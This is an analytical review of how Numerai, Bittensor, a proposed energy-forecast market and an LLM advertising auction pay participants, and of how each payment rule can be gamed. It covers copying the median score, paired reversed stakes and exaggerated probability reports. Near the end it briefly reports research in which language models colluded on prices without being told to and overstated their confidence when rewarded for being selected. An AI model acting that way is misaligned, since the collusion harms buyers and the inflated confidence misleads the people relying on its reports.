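Numerai and Bittensor already pay real money to people whose models forecast well or score other models reliably. Researchers have specified a market for energy forecasts and an auction for influence over generated text, but have demonstrated them only in simulations and examples.

### Numerai

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on predictions from outside modellers. In each round, a modeller submits a model's predictions for a set of stocks and may stake NMR, the company's cryptocurrency, on those predictions. Numerai weights the staked predictions by stake and combines them into its Meta Model. Unstaked predictions get a score but no weight under Numerai's *Staking* rules.

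In Numerai's tournament, a good record adds to a model's weight only if the modeller stakes the winnings. Scoring a round takes 60 days, and 64 rounds run at once. A modeller with 64 NMR can stake 1 NMR on each round and so lose at most 1/64 of the total in any one of them. The Weighted-Score Update (WSU) limits the damage from bad rounds in a similar way, by having components risk only a fraction of their share.

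From round 1393, which opened on 6 November 2026, the profit on each NMR staked is

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC,

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 2. NCORR measures how well the predictions correlate with the stocks' later performance, and NMMC measures what they add to the Meta Model. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 would earn 0.48 NMR. Numerai pays the profits itself and destroys the NMR that modellers lose, so they aren't betting against each other.

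The second term gives modellers a reason to leave out whatever the Meta Model already contains. Suppose a modeller expects two stocks to do equally well, and the Meta Model already favours the first. Ranking the second higher can then earn more than ranking them equally. That ranking misstates the modeller's belief, but it may be what Numerai wants, since the other models already supply what this one leaves out.

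Numerai limits losses more tightly than profits, which creates a less useful incentive. A modeller could stake 1 NMR on a set of predictions and 1 NMR on their exact reverse. If reversing the predictions reverses both scores, and the formula gives 2 for one set and −2 for the other, the modeller gains 2 NMR and loses only 1. Numerai then pays a net 1 NMR for two sets of predictions that cancel out in the Meta Model. This works only if the scores are extreme enough to reach the limit on losses. It could not have worked before round 1393, because the limits on profit and loss were equal until then.

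Numerai also planned to reduce profits, starting with round 1399 in mid-November, for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. A model with an average "churn" of 0.1 or less would keep its full profit, one with 0.2 would keep 54%, and one with 0.3 would keep 24%. The plan would not reduce losses. A modeller whose forecast has changed sharply would then have a reason to report only part of the change.

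Numerai gives random and adversarial submissions as a reason for requiring stakes, but its staking rules describe no actual attack. It documented a different problem in its forum post *changing scoring payouts again to mmc only*, where it complained that some modellers were earning NMR while hurting the fund's performance. They could do so because they had not staked on the score that measured their contribution. Numerai responded by paying only for contribution, although its current formula includes a correlation term again.

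Numerai once also paid bonuses for a high rank, according to a user's reply in the forum thread *Question on Staking and Payouts*. Dropping the bonuses removed one reason to take risks to finish near the top. But modellers can still enter many models without a stake, wait for the scores, and put money on the best. Some of those will have scored well by luck, and the modeller may not know which.

### Bittensor

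Bittensor is a network of markets, called subnets, that each provide an AI service such as answering prompts. "Miners" supply the service and "validators" score the miners. Both earn TAO, the network's cryptocurrency. A validator's influence depends on how much TAO it and its backers have staked.

The payment rule compares validators with each other instead of with an outcome. For each miner, it finds the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores and lowers any higher score to that median. Each validator then receives a share of the reward linked to that miner in proportion to its stake multiplied by its resulting score.

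Suppose validators A, B and C have equal stakes. A and C evaluate two miners and honestly report different scores. B does no evaluation and reports the midpoint of A's and C's last published scores, which are still current.

| Validator | Scores for the two miners | Scores after reduction | Share of validators' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 | 32.1% |
| B (copies) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 35.7% |
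| C | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 32.1% |

B earns 11% more than A or C and has no evaluation costs. The real rule also smooths rewards over time. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation behind the network, argues that reporting the consensus maximises a validator's reward in a single round. The proof assumes that the validator's report doesn't affect what the miners earn.

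Opentensor had seen validators copy weights and earn at least as much as honest ones. *The Weight Copying Problem*, which Bittensor updated in August 2026, describes many large copiers who calculated the median weights and earned more per unit of stake than any honest validator. *Weight Copying*, from Taostats, a site that tracks Bittensor, adds that some miners ignore validators with small stakes. A new validator may therefore copy weights to show the good returns that attract backers.

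Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. They work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Validators' rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake and about 0.50 with their performance scores. For miners, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, so the owners of those wallets could set the median score for everyone by coordinating the scores they gave.

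Lui and Sun measure a validator's performance by its agreement with the median, which copiers maximise. The correlation between performance and reward is therefore weak evidence about the quality of evaluation. They also suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for agreement, but this could encourage copying.

Opentensor's remedy is commit-reveal. Validators submit sealed scores and reveal them later, so a copier sees only old scores. Opentensor used past data from 30 subnets to simulate a copier with 5% of the stake. With a long enough delay, the copier's return per unit of stake fell below the median validator's on 20 subnets, and a delay of 1.2 hours was enough on five of those. None of the delays tested had this effect on the other ten.

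Copying remained profitable even for simulated copiers that earned less than the median return. A copier's main alternative is to stake its TAO with an honest validator and pay an 18% fee, which leaves it with about 82% of the honest return. All the simulated copiers earned more than that. A copier that earns 95% of the median return may also do better than an honest validator, if evaluation costs more than 5% of the honest validator's rewards.

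Earlier versions of commit-reveal also had a loophole. Validators opened their own scores, so a validator could wait to see the others' scores and leave its own sealed if opening them would reduce its reward. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, version 4 closed the loophole by encrypting scores so that every set opens automatically.

In August 2026 the feature was still off unless the subnet's owner enabled it. It also works only if miners' relative performance keeps changing. If the rankings change too little, old scores remain accurate and, as Bittensor concedes, "nothing can prevent weight copying".

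TrustedStake, a firm that stakes TAO for its customers, claims that copiers' advantage in yield is now negligible, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. But the firm has an interest in the claim and gives its own system part of the credit. Lui and Sun's data can't settle the question because they end about two months after the launch of version 3.0, which Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates to December 2024.

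For services with no correct answer, Opentensor suggests peer prediction, which pays two validators for agreeing about the same task and subtracts their agreement across different tasks. Two validators that rate everything as good would then earn nothing. A validator that could see the other's scores would still profit by copying them, so peer prediction would also need sealed scores. Opentensor also suggests inserting occasional tasks with known answers and imposing large penalties for failing them, but it left this for future work.

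### A market for energy forecasts

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a market designed for buyers such as wind farm operators. The buyer submits its own forecast and offers to pay for a better one. Forecasters submit probabilities with cash wagers, and the market combines the forecasts using the wagers as weights. It ignores past performance so that buyers can post any kind of task.

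Each forecaster receives the weighted-score payment, which is truthful, plus a share of the buyer's payment, U:

U · sᵢmᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼmⱼ.

Here mᵢ is forecaster i's wager and sᵢ is its score. Only forecasters who beat the buyer's forecast get a share, and the buyer pays nothing if the combined forecast is worse than its own.

This second payment rewards exaggeration. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of strong wind at 0.5 and pays 1,000 for any improvement on that estimate. Forecasters wager 1,000 in total, and all believe the chance is 0.6. If the wind is strong, they share the 1,000. If it isn't, they get nothing from the buyer, however far off they were. A forecaster that wagered 100 expects a profit of 60 from reporting 0.6, but about 64 from reporting 0.76. If the buyer paid in proportion to the improvement, exaggerating would raise the payment as well as the forecaster's share of it.

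A forecaster with more influence can gain much more. With only two forecasters and equal wagers, if one reports 0.6, the other can report 0.39 and bring the average just below 0.5. It then collects the whole 1,000 if the wind is weak. Its expected profit rises from 300 to about 398, even though it believes strong wind is more likely.

Raja and colleagues call their rule "conditionally truthful", arguing that a forecaster won't have enough information or influence to exploit the second payment. That is plausible for the report of 0.39, which depends on knowing the other forecast, but milder exaggeration requires only a good guess about which side of the buyer's forecast the others are on.

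A forecaster can also gain a lot of influence for a small additional loss. In one of their examples, three forecasters wager 100 each and score 0.943, 0.845 and 0.483, and the lowest scorer loses 27.4. If it wagered 500, its weight would rise from 33% to 71%, but by their formula it would lose only 58.7. They give the loss as 41.1, which is the correct figure for a wager of 200. Someone with an outside reason to distort the forecast might think the added influence was worth the loss.

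Raja and colleagues simulated the market with real wind power data from a 2014 forecasting competition. Four forecasting models had total scores between 20.25 and 21.05 over 24 hours. The combined forecast scored 21.01, slightly below the best model, although they describe it as better than all four. None of the models reported strategically, so the study illustrates the payments but doesn't test the incentives. They proposed a competition as the next step, but no trial of their rule with real forecasters appears to have followed.

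### Auctions for influence over generated text

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) considers an auction for advertisers who want to influence the same piece of text. Each advertiser submits a bid and has a language model that gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The auction averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids, and draws the next token from the result. The probabilities express what advertisers want the text to contain, so no later outcome can show that they were wrong.

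An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token in its favour, and it then pays the lowest bid that would have made the same change, as in a second-price auction. Dütting and colleagues show that a higher bid moves the combined probabilities closer to the advertiser's own and costs more. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't guarantee this. With that method, two advertisers who both want a token to have a probability of 0.5 could end up with 0.56 because they disagree about the other tokens.

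The payment rule doesn't stop an advertiser from exaggerating its probabilities. Suppose an airline wants "fly" to have a probability of 0.8, while a hotel bids 1 and wants it to have 0.3. The rest of the probability goes to "stay".

| Airline's bid | Airline's report | Combined probability of "fly" | Airline's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (honest) | 0.55 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.135 |
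| 2.33 | 0.8 (honest) | 0.65 | 0.252 |

By exaggerating, the airline gets the same result as with the higher bid at about half the price.

Dütting and colleagues assume that the auction has access to the models. They also think it implausible that an advertiser could usefully misreport the probabilities, because advertisers care about the finished text and it's hard to predict how changing one token will affect it. In their demonstration, however, the advertisers used the same model with different prompts, so an advertiser might be able to exaggerate by writing a pushier prompt.

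The demonstration used a modified version of Google's Bard and fictitious brands. An airline and a resort got joint advertisements when their bids were similar. When two rival hotels bid similar amounts, the averaging rule sometimes mixed up their names and produced advertisements for a "Gamma Resort" or "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder.

Dütting and colleagues describe no commercial use and no manipulation by real advertisers. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) criticises the burden of collecting preferences for every token and prefers bids on the finished text. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, lists the auction among the main developments in its field.

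### Strategy by people and by models

The clearest documented manipulation in these systems is the copying by people who run validators on Bittensor. At Numerai, people choose which models to enter and how much to stake. Training a stock-prediction model only on past data gives it no incentive to shade its predictions for a higher payout, but its owner can adjust them before submitting.

The evidence that models themselves behave strategically comes from other settings. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* cites research in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Simpler Q-learning programs had done the same. In laboratory tests that rewarded them for being selected, language models have also overstated their confidence. These results suggest that similar behaviour is possible in a forecasting market, but they don't show that it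 has happened.

### Which truthful rules these systems use

| System | Truthful rule | Reason for departing from it, or not using one |
|---|---|---|
| Numerai | None | To reward predictions that improve the fund's results |
| Bittensor | None | The true quality of a service is often unavailable |
| Energy market | Weighted-score payment, with an untruthful bonus | Wagers alone ignore the forecast's value to the buyer |
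| Text auction | Second-price payment for bids, but nothing to keep probabilities honest | Full preferences are impractical to collect, and misreporting seems implausible |

None of the four systems sets weights with WSU or with lotteries such as FPL-ELF. These methods need outcomes to score and the same components in every round, and the text auction, the one-off energy tasks and many Bittensor services lack at least one of these. Numerai has both, but it wants to pay more for models that add something new to its Meta Model. WSU would give two equally accurate models the same reward even if one only repeated what the Meta Model already contained.
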